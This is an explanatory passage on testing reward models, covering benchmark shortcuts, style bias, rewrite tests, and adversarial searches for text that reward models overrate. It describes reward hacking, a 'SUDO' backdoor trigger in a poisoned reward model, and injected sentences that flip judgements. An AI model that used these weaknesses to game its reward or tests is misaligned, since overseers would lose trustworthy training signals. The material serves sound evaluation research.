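| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 91.8 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 63.9 | 45.0 | 73.9 |

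Focus was among the easiest subsets for the specialised reward models, although its method derives from the one used to build the pairs that earlier reward models did badly on. Reward models had improved since 2023, but the test had also changed. Malik and colleagues did not filter Focus for cases that mislead a judge, and they drew the responses from a varied pool of models instead of having a stronger model write the wrong answers. The near-perfect scores therefore don't show that reward models had overcome the problem that LLMBar exposed.

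Training data had a large effect on Focus scores. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting model on two preference datasets, Tulu and Skywork. The best one trained on Tulu scored 71.3% on Focus and 74.3% on Factuality. With Skywork, Focus rose to 93.7% and Factuality fell to 62.9%. The reward model trained on Skywork may have learned to check whether a response is relevant, or only to recognise some other feature of the irrelevant responses in Focus.

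Deliberate errors can be easier to detect than ordinary ones. In the Factuality subset, some of the wrong responses contained mistakes that a language model had made on its own, and others came from a model told to insert subtle errors. Reward models scored lowest on the subset when all the rejected responses contained natural mistakes. This is a risk for hand-built tests in general, because inserting errors on purpose may leave traces that wrong answers in ordinary use don't have.

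### Shortcuts inside the test

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for such traces automatically. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false of a given text. A program then tests whether each pattern predicts the label and repeats the test on held-out examples. The method found predictive patterns in five of the six subsets of RewardBench 2.

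In Focus, 82% of the responses longer than 300 words were rejected ones. That sounds unremarkable, since three quarters of all responses are rejected, but the shorter responses give a different picture. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 6.39, which is the odds of rejection for a long response divided by the odds for a shorter one. The share of shorter responses that were rejected follows from the two figures:

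odds of rejection, long responses = 0.82 / 0.18 = 4.6

odds of rejection, shorter responses = 4.6 / 6.39 = 0.71

Odds of 0.71 correspond to a probability of 0.71/1.71, or about 42%. So about 58% of the shorter responses were chosen, compared with the 25% expected if length were unrelated to which response was chosen. Bullet points and the phrase "In summary" were also associated with rejection. A reward model that scored long, heavily formatted responses slightly lower would do better on Focus even if its scores didn't depend on whether the responses answered the prompt.

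Elsewhere, some surface cues were associated with better responses and others with worse ones. In Math, 86% of the responses containing the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" were correct. The phrase may be a habit of one of the stronger models in the pool, in which case it is a clue to which model wrote the response rather than to the quality of the working. In Factuality, section headings were associated with the chosen response, and in Ties, responses much longer than their prompts were more likely to be wrong.

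Some patterns on the list are not shortcuts. The strongest ones come from the Safety subset, where apologies and refusal phrases predict the chosen response. Refusing is usually right there, and a refusal has to contain refusal wording. Ravuru and Srivastava make the same point about film reviews, where words such as "wonderful" predict a positive label because they express the opinion that the label records.

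They also did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns. Their main experiments used older, smaller text classifiers, and a pattern in the data did not always affect the model. Ten patterns predicted the labels in a dataset about logical relations between sentences. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of about 10 affected neither model. The audit of RewardBench 2 therefore shows that shortcuts are available, but not how much of any reward model's score depends on them.

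The risk is greater when developers tune an evaluator on part of a benchmark and test it on the rest. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) did this with RewardBench 2, using 100 cases from each of five subsets to develop evaluation "skills", or guidance for judges, and the other 1,263 cases as the test. Because both sets come from the same source, they probably share the same patterns. Guidance that happened to favour short responses in the Focus subset could succeed on the test cases for the same reason it succeeded on the 100 development cases.

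Precise Instruction Following was the only subset in which none of the 95 proposed patterns predicted the label. This may be because Malik and colleagues took all four responses to each prompt from the same language model. They did this to keep general quality from interfering with the constraint, but it would also remove many differences in style between the chosen response and the others. With only 160 prompts, the search could also have missed a weak pattern. All four evaluators in the table scored lowest on this subset. The lack of shortcuts may partly explain the low scores, but checking every word of a response for the letter u is also hard in itself. RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, controls style more directly by giving the same content in different styles.

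## Tests that change the style and keep the content

A controlled rewrite is a copy of a response with one surface cue changed, such as a longer or more technical version that makes the same claims. If y is the original response to a prompt x, and y′ is the rewrite, the effect of the cue on a reward model's score is

effect = r(x, y′) - r(x, y)

If two versions of a response are equally correct and informative, any difference in their scores must come from the cue. Votes and hand-built pairs don't support this inference.

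An effect above zero is a fault only if it is large enough to outweigh an error, or if people don't share the preference.

### Right and wrong answers in three styles

Liu and colleagues published RM-Bench in October 2024 to measure whether style can outweigh an error. Earlier tests often took the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could succeed by recognising the strong model's style. In about four fifths of RM-Bench's prompts, GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answer. The test covers four subjects:

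- **Chat (183 prompts).** GPT-4o answered a factual question. A second prompt, with 23 worked examples of corrupted sentences, then got it to add an error to its answer. Annotators checked that the first answer was right and the second wrong, and only 183 of 519 candidate prompts survived.
- **Math (529) and Code (228).** GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt. They used reference answers to check the mathematics and automatic tests to check the code.
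- **Safety (441).** Some prompts only sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, and the wrong response is a refusal. Others are harmful, and the right response is a refusal. A Llama model without safety training wrote the harmful answers.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with headings, bold type and lists, which it produces in Markdown, a simple markup language. Liu and colleagues had it rewrite each answer as detailed plain text, and then summarise the plain text as a concise answer. Each prompt therefore has three right answers and three wrong ones, which make nine pairs:

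| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average over the diagonal, where the two answers have the same style. Easy accuracy is the average over the lower triangle, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. Hard accuracy is the average over the upper triangle, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

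A reward model unaffected by style would have roughly the same accuracy in all three groups. One that always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on Easy, 0% on Hard and about 50% on Normal, which averages to 50%, the same as guessing. A preference for short answers can produce a good score on Chat Hard, but it doesn't raise the average here because it lowers accuracy on Easy as much as it raises accuracy on Hard.

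### The size of the style effect

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table gives accuracy in percent for the three scalar reward models with the highest averages and for SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chatbot trained with DPO.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 70.0 |
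| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

The Skywork model lost 42 points between Easy and Hard, although both groups draw on the same sets of right and wrong answers. One can compare the effect of style with the effect of correctness by converting each accuracy p to log-odds:

Easy: ln(0.890 / 0.110) = 2.09

Normal: ln(0.747 / 0.253) = 1.08

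Hard: ln(0.466 / 0.534) = -0.14

When the styles match, correctness adds 1.08 on this scale. A favourable style adds another 1.01, and an unfavourable one subtracts 1.22. Style therefore affected this reward model's scores about as much as correctness did. The comparison is rough because it pools four very different subjects.

SOLAR has the opposite bias, toward plain answers. Its log-odds are 0.30 on Easy, 0.74 on Normal and 0.82 on Hard, so it does worst when the right answer is the more elaborate one. Its bias is smaller than Skywork's, and it had the highest average of all the models on Chat (78.6%), but it was less accurate than Skywork overall when styles matched. Ranking the models by Hard accuracy alone would put SOLAR far above Skywork, partly because of SOLAR's bias.

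In RM-Bench, the Skywork model's accuracy was 70.1% over all nine pairings, and its Hard accuracy was 46.6%. The abstract gives the 46.6% as the average performance of state-of-the-art reward models under interference from style, which makes the number easy to misread.

Accuracy also varied widely between the four subjects averaged in the 46.6%. Skywork's Hard accuracy was 33.9% on Chat, 28.4% on Math and 30.7% on Code. The four subjects count equally, so its Hard accuracy on Safety must have been about 93%. Style hardly mattered on Safety, where one response refused and the other complied. On the other three subjects, where one response contained a mistake, Skywork gave the more elaborate wrong answer the higher score about 69% of the time.

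A reward model can also have a strong style preference in one subject and none in another. On Math, internlm2-20b-reward scored nearly the same on Easy (64.9%), Normal (68.2%) and Hard (67.4%). On Chat, its score fell from 92.4% on Easy to 73.4% on Normal and 23.7% on Hard.

Like the URM models, Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. Liu and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that the correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones only on Safety. On Math and Code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so scoring correctness separately didn't enable the model to find the errors.

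### The same model trained on different preferences

Liu and colleagues also tested four reward models built on the same 13-billion-parameter language model, Tulu 2. Each learned from 60,000 preference pairs from a different dataset. The datasets included Stack Exchange, drawn from a network of question-and-answer websites, and Nectar, a public preference dataset.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
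|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 |
| Nectar | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 |
| Stack Exchange | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 |
| Chatbot Arena | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 |

The reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes could barely tell right answers from wrong ones when the styles matched, but it favoured the more elaborate answer by a wide margin. This fits the regression on Chatbot Arena votes, in which length had by far the largest weight of any style feature. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the responses people compared, so the voters' taste may not fully explain the result.

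Models trained with DPO on the same four datasets had average accuracy 2 to 5 points higher than the scalar reward models. This advantage depended on dividing the DPO model's probabilities by the starting model's, as the formula for the implicit reward requires. When Liu and colleagues left that step out, the accuracy of the DPO model trained on Chatbot Arena data fell from 57.5% to 47.8%. This is unsurprising, because the raw probability of a response falls with nearly every word added to it, whatever its quality.

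All these scores are for reward models from 2024. Developers have since raised Hard accuracy, including through the training used for the 2025 Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Liu and colleagues reported a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies.

### The same change to both responses

RM-Bench gives the two responses different styles, whereas Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, mostly made the same kind of change to both responses or changed only the prompt. They then checked whether the reward model still ranked the responses in the same order. Adding quotation marks to an answer may make it slightly worse, but adding them to both answers shouldn't change which is better.

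They applied 28 transformations to pairs from RewardBench, using each one only on the pairs it suited. The transformations fall into three families:

- Fixed templates add something empty, such as ten quotation marks on each side of the text or the words "and true is true" repeated at the end.
- Naturalistic changes imitate everyday noise, with typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back.
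- Targeted changes apply only to code, mathematics or safety. One adds the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the incorrect one.

Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar and three generative reward models from the top of the RewardBench ranking in December 2024. Accuracy fell for both large and small models, and some of the more adversarial transformations pushed it below 50%. The scalar model that was best of the seven before the inputs were changed lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

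In every mathematics pair in RewardBench, the right solution puts its final answer in a box and the wrong solution puts it under the heading "Answer". Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the working unchanged. Accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%. The right solutions' scores went down and the wrong solutions' scores went up, so part of the original accuracy must have come from the format. But 73% is still well above guessing, so the reward models weren't relying on the format alone.

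Wu and colleagues broke down results by subject for their own reward model, trained in the ordinary way on HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated responses. The table shows the model's accuracy before and after the transformations, and how many percentage points accuracy fell when the only change was a paraphrase.

| RewardBench section | Before | After, all transformations | Fall from paraphrase alone |
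|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 6.6 |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 4.9 |

Outside Safety, paraphrasing did much less damage than the average transformation. Chatbots reword their answers all the time but rarely put them in quotation marks, so the drops caused by paraphrasing are a better guide to errors in ordinary use. They are also harder to excuse, because a paraphrase is normal text.

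Some of the other drops in performance have little to do with surface cues. For example, one transformation encodes the prompt by shifting every letter 13 places in the alphabet. A reward model that fails this test may be unable to decode the question, and so have no basis for identifying the better answer.

Wu and colleagues also found that some transformations with little effect on accuracy still changed the scores substantially, which matters when a policy trains on those scores. Other researchers have since adopted the test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, applies it to reward models built from Gemma and Qwen language models.

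### Comparing reward models with people

Neither test measures whether people would also prefer the rewritten answer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human votes on their rewrites in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To produce each pair, the researchers had GPT-4o write an answer, rewrite it to add the cue, and then rewrite that version to remove the cue. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original.

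The second rewrite is included because rewriting can change a text in unintended ways. Suppose that jargon raises the score by 0.2, and that any rewrite by GPT-4o also smooths out clumsy phrases, which raises it by 0.3. The version with jargon will then score 0.5 above the original. If the second rewrite removes the jargon but keeps the smoother phrasing, it will score 0.3 above the original. The difference between the two rewrites, 0.2, is the effect of jargon alone.

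Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs for each cue and collected three human judgements on each pair. They tested four scalar reward models trained on the same collection of preference data, along with three judges. They report two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the version with the cue.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the evaluator's choice differs from the majority of people.

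Across all the cues, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Judging bias on a single cue requires both this disagreement rate and the rate at which the models preferred the version with the cue. The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

Even that low figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If people choose the version with the cue in a share h of the pairs, a reward model chooses it in a share m, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on this share of pairs:

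h(1 - m) + m(1 - h)

With h and m both at 0.9, this comes to 18%. The reward models and the people mostly agreed about lists because both nearly always chose them.

Sycophancy shows the opposite pattern. The reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs. Both chose the flattering version about half the time, so unrelated choices would have produced about 50% disagreement. The disagreement therefore reflects different choices about which flattering answers were good, rather than a general preference for flattery in the reward models. The judges, however, preferred the flattering version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

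The reward models failed most clearly on jargon and vagueness. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested these cues, and they favoured the vaguer or more jargon-heavy response much more often than people did. The failure was milder for length, where the models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time.

These figures are approximate. With 100 pairs, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 10 points. People could also call a pair a tie, and under the definition of miscalibration, anything short of a majority for the cue counts as a vote against it. A reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, so it may be marked wrong for scoring the version with the cue higher when people saw no difference.

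Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The formula from the discussion of weak cues, ln(p / (1 - p)), converts these rates to score gaps of 0.64 and 0.18, so reward models could fit the data better by favouring lists and jargon.

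People's preference for jargon was weaker in the controlled pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a cue more easily when it is isolated. Another possible reason is that technical language in ordinary answers often comes from a writer who knows the subject, and people may be choosing those answers for the knowledge. A reward model trained on these choices can learn to reward the jargon itself, as it can with an assertive tone.

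### Rewording until the preference reverses

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (May 2026) used the reward model's scores to search for changes that reverse a correct judgement, whereas the rewrites described so far were made without looking at the scores. The paper started only from pairs that the reward model ranked correctly, and changed them in three ways.

The first was guided paraphrasing. A program used the gradient, which measures how much the output changes for a tiny change in the input, to calculate how strongly each word in the two responses influenced the difference between their scores. GPT-4o then reworded the five most influential places in each response without changing the meaning. The program repeated this up to 15 times and stopped as soon as the preference reversed.

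The second was pattern injection, which adds a sentence to the end of each response. The better response got a warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and the worse one got an assurance that it was helpful and safe. The test used five such pairs of sentences and counted a reversal if any pair made the reward model prefer the worse response.

The third used a backdoor, a hidden weakness planted during training, in a reward model that other researchers had trained on data with 10% poisoned examples. Adding the word "SUDO" to the prompt reversed 92.5% of the model's correct judgements on hh-rlhf. This confirms that the backdoor works, but it isn't evidence about unpoisoned reward models.

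The table gives the share of initially correct judgements that the first two methods reversed. Both Skywork models belong to the V2 series, and Beaver-7B is a reward model trained for safety. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Reward model | hh-rlhf, paraphrase | hh-rlhf, injection | TruthfulQA, paraphrase | TruthfulQA, injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 36.0% | 63.1% | 85.0% |
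| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.8% | 33.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% |
| Beaver-7B | 53.2% | 76.0% | 60.0% | 99.4% |

The first Skywork model's judgements were unstable even though it had the highest average on RewardBench 2, a standard test, among the 2025 evaluators compared earlier. The 41.0% figure is the rate at which up to 15 rounds of rewriting, aimed at the most sensitive words, found a version that changed the model's judgement, so it does not measure how often an ordinary paraphrase would do so. The paraphrases in reWordBench involved no such search, and they lowered the accuracy of the reward model that Wu and colleagues trained by only 5 to 12 points.

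The fall in accuracy and the reversal rate also measure different things. The fall in accuracy is a net change, in which newly correct judgements offset newly incorrect ones. The reversal rate is the share of initially correct judgements that become incorrect. For the first Skywork model on hh-rlhf, paraphrasing reversed 586 judgements, or 25% of all 2,312 pairs.

The TruthfulQA figures deserve less weight. Before any rewording, both Skywork models agreed with the labels on only 28.4% of the pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Mistaken labels may be part of the reason. The response labeled better was the dataset's own best answer, and the one labeled worse was a Llama model's answer that scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference answers. A true answer in different words could score low, and a reward model that preferred it would be marked wrong. The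 reversal rates cover only the minority of pairs on which the reward model agreed with these labels.

The same paper proposes a repair that uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating a model's internal activity into simpler features.

### When a rewrite changes the content

The results above depend on whether the rewrites kept the content fixed. A language model wrote most of them, and each study guarded against unwanted changes in its own way.

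In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove the Markdown without altering the content. They used annotators, reference answers and automatic tests to establish which of the original answers were right and which were wrong, but these checks did not establish that the three styles contained the same information. Some of the lengths suggest that they did not. Removing the Markdown cut the average correct Safety response from 385 tokens to 172, far more than the markup itself can account for. In the published example about Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version describes the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, and the plain version omits all three.

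The concise answers differ even more, since they are summaries. On Chat, the average concise right answer has 40 tokens, and the average wrong answer with Markdown has 489. A Hard pair can therefore compare one correct sentence with a page that is mostly correct but contains one error. Some readers might reasonably find the page more useful, so a low Hard score reflects a preference for extra information as well as for style. The Normal pairs aren't perfectly matched either, because the detailed wrong answers on Chat are about 16% longer than the right ones.

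A rewrite can also make an error more or less visible. In one Code problem, the function must round halves away from zero, but the wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding, which doesn't do this. The detailed version includes a false statement that the code rounds correctly, while the concise version has the same code without that statement, so a reader is less likely to notice the mistake.

Some of the changes Wu and colleagues made are more certain to keep the content than others. Their templates leave the original words in place, and the tool they used to compress programs doesn't change what the programs do. For back-translation, word deletion and conversion to speech and back, they required the old and new text to have a similarity of at least 0.7, using a separate language model to measure it. They checked a small number of paraphrases by hand.

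Applying the same change to both responses gives some further protection, but it can damage one response more than the other. In one published example, the prompt asks for two ocean animals, and the right answer, "Dolphin and shark," becomes "Dolphin in Shark" after conversion to speech and back. The longer wrong answer lists three animals and is still easy to follow despite one misheard word.

Bharadwaj and colleagues' double rewrite removes changes that both versions share, but can't remove content that GPT-4o adds along with the cue. Their example of a longer answer about exercise adds jogging, a target of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. Vagueness isn't strictly a surface cue, because a vague answer omits specific facts and so changes the content. These changes are less damaging to the main result because people voted on the same texts that the reward models saw. The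 votes still show where people and models disagree, even if one can't be sure which feature of the text caused the disagreement.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* defines a meaning-preserving change as one after which people would still prefer the same response. For the paraphrases, it relied on instructing GPT-4o to make only local edits and keep the meaning, but the tone could still shift. In one example, a user describes drinking heavily to feel better, and the better response begins in a serious tone, observing that alcohol seems to be a way of calming down. The paraphrase opens with "Wow" and calls alcohol the user's "go-to for unwinding", which might well make a reader think less of the reply.

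Pattern injection raises a larger doubt because a warning that a correct answer may be misleading is itself a false statement, and it gives the reader a reason to distrust the answer. A person who couldn't check the facts might also switch to the response with an assurance. Human votes on the altered pairs, like those Bharadwaj and colleagues collected, would show how many reversals are errors that people would not make.

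## Automatic search for responses that are wrongly rewarded

Fixed test pairs cover only the weaknesses their makers thought of, so a reward model could pass every test described so far and still overrate responses for other reasons. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) raises the same problem for models that grade steps of reasoning, which often miss kinds of error absent from their training examples. The paper therefore trains its grading model against an opponent.

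In an automatic search, a generator writes responses, the target reward model scores them, and the generator shifts its writing towards whatever scores well. Ordinary RLHF works the same way, and a high score might mean that the response is good. A search therefore also needs a standard of quality independent of the target, to separate overrated responses from deserving ones. The guided paraphrasing described earlier started with labelled pairs and tried to keep their meaning, so it could use the existing labels as its standard. A search that writes new responses has no existing labels, and it produces far more text than people can read.

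### Fooling one reward model but not another

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used a second reward model as the standard. Their method, Adv-RM, comes mainly from the chip maker NVIDIA. It trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write responses that the target scores well and the second reward model scores badly. If R₁ is the target's score and R₂ the second model's, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the language model earns

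R₁(x, y) - λR₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) - C otherwise

The threshold T(x) is the target's average score for the starting model's ordinary answers to prompt x. The constant C is large enough that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it.

Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so lowering the second model's score by one standard deviation counts at least eight times as much as raising the target's score by the same amount. In effect, the search looks for the response that the second model scores lowest among those the target still scores above average.

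A filter then keeps only the responses that pass the threshold and whose R₁ - λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's ordinary answers.

To count successes without human labels, the researchers set up a synthetic experiment in which a large reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, supplied the gold reward. It relabelled a public preference dataset, and they trained two smaller reward models on the new labels. These two differed only in the order in which they saw the data. One served as the target and the other as the second model. The researchers used two criteria for success:

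- **Standard:** the target scores response y₁ above response y₂, but the gold reward ranks them the other way round.
- **Strict:** the target scores the response above the starting model's average, but its gold reward is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average.

The strict criterion exists because two responses of nearly equal quality can meet the standard one by chance. The paper describes the strict criterion as the bottom 5% of the starting model's answers, although on a bell curve it would be the bottom 2.5%. The table gives success rates in percent on test prompts.

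| Method | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100 | 100 |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8 | 0 |
| Ordinary training continued for too long | 7.59 | 1.34 |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0 | 0 |

Adv-RM had four attempts per prompt, and the researchers kept the one whose scores from the two reward models differed most. TextFooler and StyleAdv had 50 attempts, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the difference. For the third row, the researchers trained a policy against the target for three times the length that gave the best results. The policy often still wrote good responses, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

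Each part of the method contributed to its success. On the training prompts, strict success was 93% for the full method, 73% without the filter, 16% when the two reward models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold. Without a threshold, the search can most easily earn a high reward by writing responses that both models score low, so neither model has made an error. With equal weights, the search can settle on good responses that both models score high, but not equally.

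### What the search found

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models from the top of the RewardBench ranking, two of them NVIDIA's own. Human annotators and two language models judged whether the responses were worse. The table gives success rates in percent by the standard criterion.

| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 99 | 99 |
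| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83 | 71 | 24 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79 | 76 | 82 |

The paper summarises these results as success rates of over 80%. By human judgement the last target falls just short of that, but a one-point difference is not meaningful with only 50 samples per method. The 24% is harder to attribute to the small sample. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges too. Their scoring rule also made it harder for an attack to count as successful, because a judge had to prefer the other response in both orders. For comparison, the human annotators put the success rates of synonym replacement and over-long training between 13% and 24% on all three targets.

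Each target had a different weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward gave high scores to long texts with nonsense in the middle, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward overrated text with no punctuation. Responses that one model overrated rarely worked on another, and none transferred between the two Nemotron models. A hand-built test for missing punctuation would therefore have exposed only one of the three models, and few people would have thought to write one, because missing punctuation makes a response look worse to a human reader.

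Someone still has to read the examples Adv-RM produces to work out what the target is rewarding, but other searches produce descriptions of the biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), a language model proposes possible biases in plain words and refines them over several rounds. It found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading public reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or invented content. The paper also tested whether the search could recover deliberately planted biases, which gives some idea of how much it misses. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from only 50 scored pairs and arrived at six suspected mechanisms, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Searches that produce descriptions can report only patterns that the language model can put into words, a limit Adv-RM does not have.

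### Retraining on the failures

Adv-RM's second stage turns the failures into training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response, labelled as rejected, with an ordinary answer from the starting model, labelled as chosen. They picked ordinary answers that the target reward model had scored above average, to avoid teaching it that poor answers were good. This requires no human labelling, but it relies on nearly all the responses found by the search being wrongly rewarded.

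They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the trained policies worse, perhaps because the adversarial responses were too similar and the reward model overfitted to them.

The researchers then trained policies against the retrained reward models. In the synthetic experiment, the gold reward peaked only slightly higher than with ordinary RLHF, but it barely fell afterwards, which was the main benefit. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting model for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF. A developer who knew exactly when to stop training would gain little from this, but developers usually lack the gold reward needed to know that.

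The improvement was small on RewardBench, where the overall score rose from 83.3 to 84.0. The two rounds also tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips.

The attack's failure after two rounds is little evidence that other attacks would fail too. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, point out that the Adv-RM experiments didn't test the retrained models against standard attacks. In their own experiments, protection against one kind of attack often failed to carry over to another. They trained a reward model on a mixture of typing errors, word swaps, inserted sentences and small numerical disturbances, then ran a search that replaced words in rejected responses with others that fitted the context, for up to 512 rounds. The search made the rejected response win in 97% of cases, compared with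 99.3% for an unprotected reward model, although it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49. They also found that reward models look more robust than they are when the search has a smaller budget.

### Searching with the reward model's own scores

REFORM, a method from the University of Maryland, does not use a second reward model. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) look for both good responses that score too low and bad ones that score too high. They judge a response's quality by which policy wrote it, expecting good responses from a policy trained on human preferences and bad ones from a policy trained on the same preferences with the labels swapped.

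To find a good response that scores too low, the search writes one token at a time. At each step it takes the five tokens that the well-trained policy considers most probable and picks the token v that makes this quantity smallest:

r(x, text so far + v) - α log π(v | x, text so far)

The first term pushes the score down. The second, with weight α, keeps the text fluent by favouring tokens that are likely under the policy. The search for overrated bad responses uses the other policy and pushes the score up. Allowing ten or more candidate tokens exposed more of these failures but made the text less readable.

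Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had suggested that these pairs influence a reward model most. They added the variants that reversed a ranking to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They used hh-rlhf and BeaverTails, a safety dataset.

The new reward models were more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling, with a slight exception for capital letters, and the average improvement was 35 to 45%. The search's published examples also contain misspellings, odd capitals and wordiness, so the test probably favours the method. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on hh-rlhf and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails, or by three and nine pairs out of 512. Keeping the original data was essential, because a reward model that continued training on the BeaverTails failures alone fell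 to 51.5%, close to guessing.

Policies trained against the new reward models wrote text that was similar in quality and slightly less harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang don't report a delay in reward hacking like the one Bukharin and colleagues found.

The source of a text is also an unreliable indicator of its quality. In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The chosen answer in the dataset suggests glitter or similar things, and scored 3.23. The rejected answer suggests cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction, and scored 0.73. The search produced a rambling, misspelt refusal, which scored -3.56, and counted it as a good response that the reward model underrated. The refusal is safer than the cat litter suggestion, but many people would find it useless as an answer to a mostly harmless question, and the reward model may have been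 right to score it low. A language model checked whether the variants were about as harmful as the originals, but this check wouldn't catch the problem. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest collecting human preferences on the variants, but they didn't do so before training on them.

### High scores for meaningless text

Both methods keep the generator close to readable language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, removed that restriction and found meaningless text that leading reward models scored above GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. These models included Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the 2025 leader on RewardBench 2. Random text scored far below GPT-5's answers, so the models don't overrate all unfamiliar text.

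A reward model can score meaningless text highly because its training data contains nothing like it, so the loss barely constrains the score. Human taste can explain a preference for length, but it can't explain this failure, since no annotator would have chosen such text. Better labels for ordinary responses would not fix it. Meaningless text also falls outside the definition of a surface cue, because it has no correct content to preserve.

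### Whether training would reach these failures

Pathmanathan and Huang object to worrying about such text because a KL penalty or best-of-n keeps the output close to what the starting model would write. If that model never produces a strange response, the reward model never scores it. Zhang and colleagues applied no KL penalty in their search, so their result doesn't show that ordinary training would end in meaningless text.

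The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives a rough idea of the protection. For response A to become as probable as response B, its score must be higher by

r(A) - r(B) = β ln( π₀(B) / π₀(A) )

In this example, β = 0.02 and scores are in standard deviations of the starting model's scores. If A is an answer without its ten punctuation marks, and the starting model omits each mark one time in a hundred, the required advantage is 0.02 × 10 × ln(99), or about 0.9. If A is instead 100 tokens of nonsense, each with a probability of one in a million, compared with one in two for an ordinary token, the required advantage is about 26.

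Training can also reinforce a response only after the policy has written it. A policy can drop its punctuation one mark at a time and get a slightly higher reward at each step, but it is very unlikely to produce a long nonsense text by chance. The objection is therefore strong for meaningless text but weak for some of the responses found with Adv-RM.

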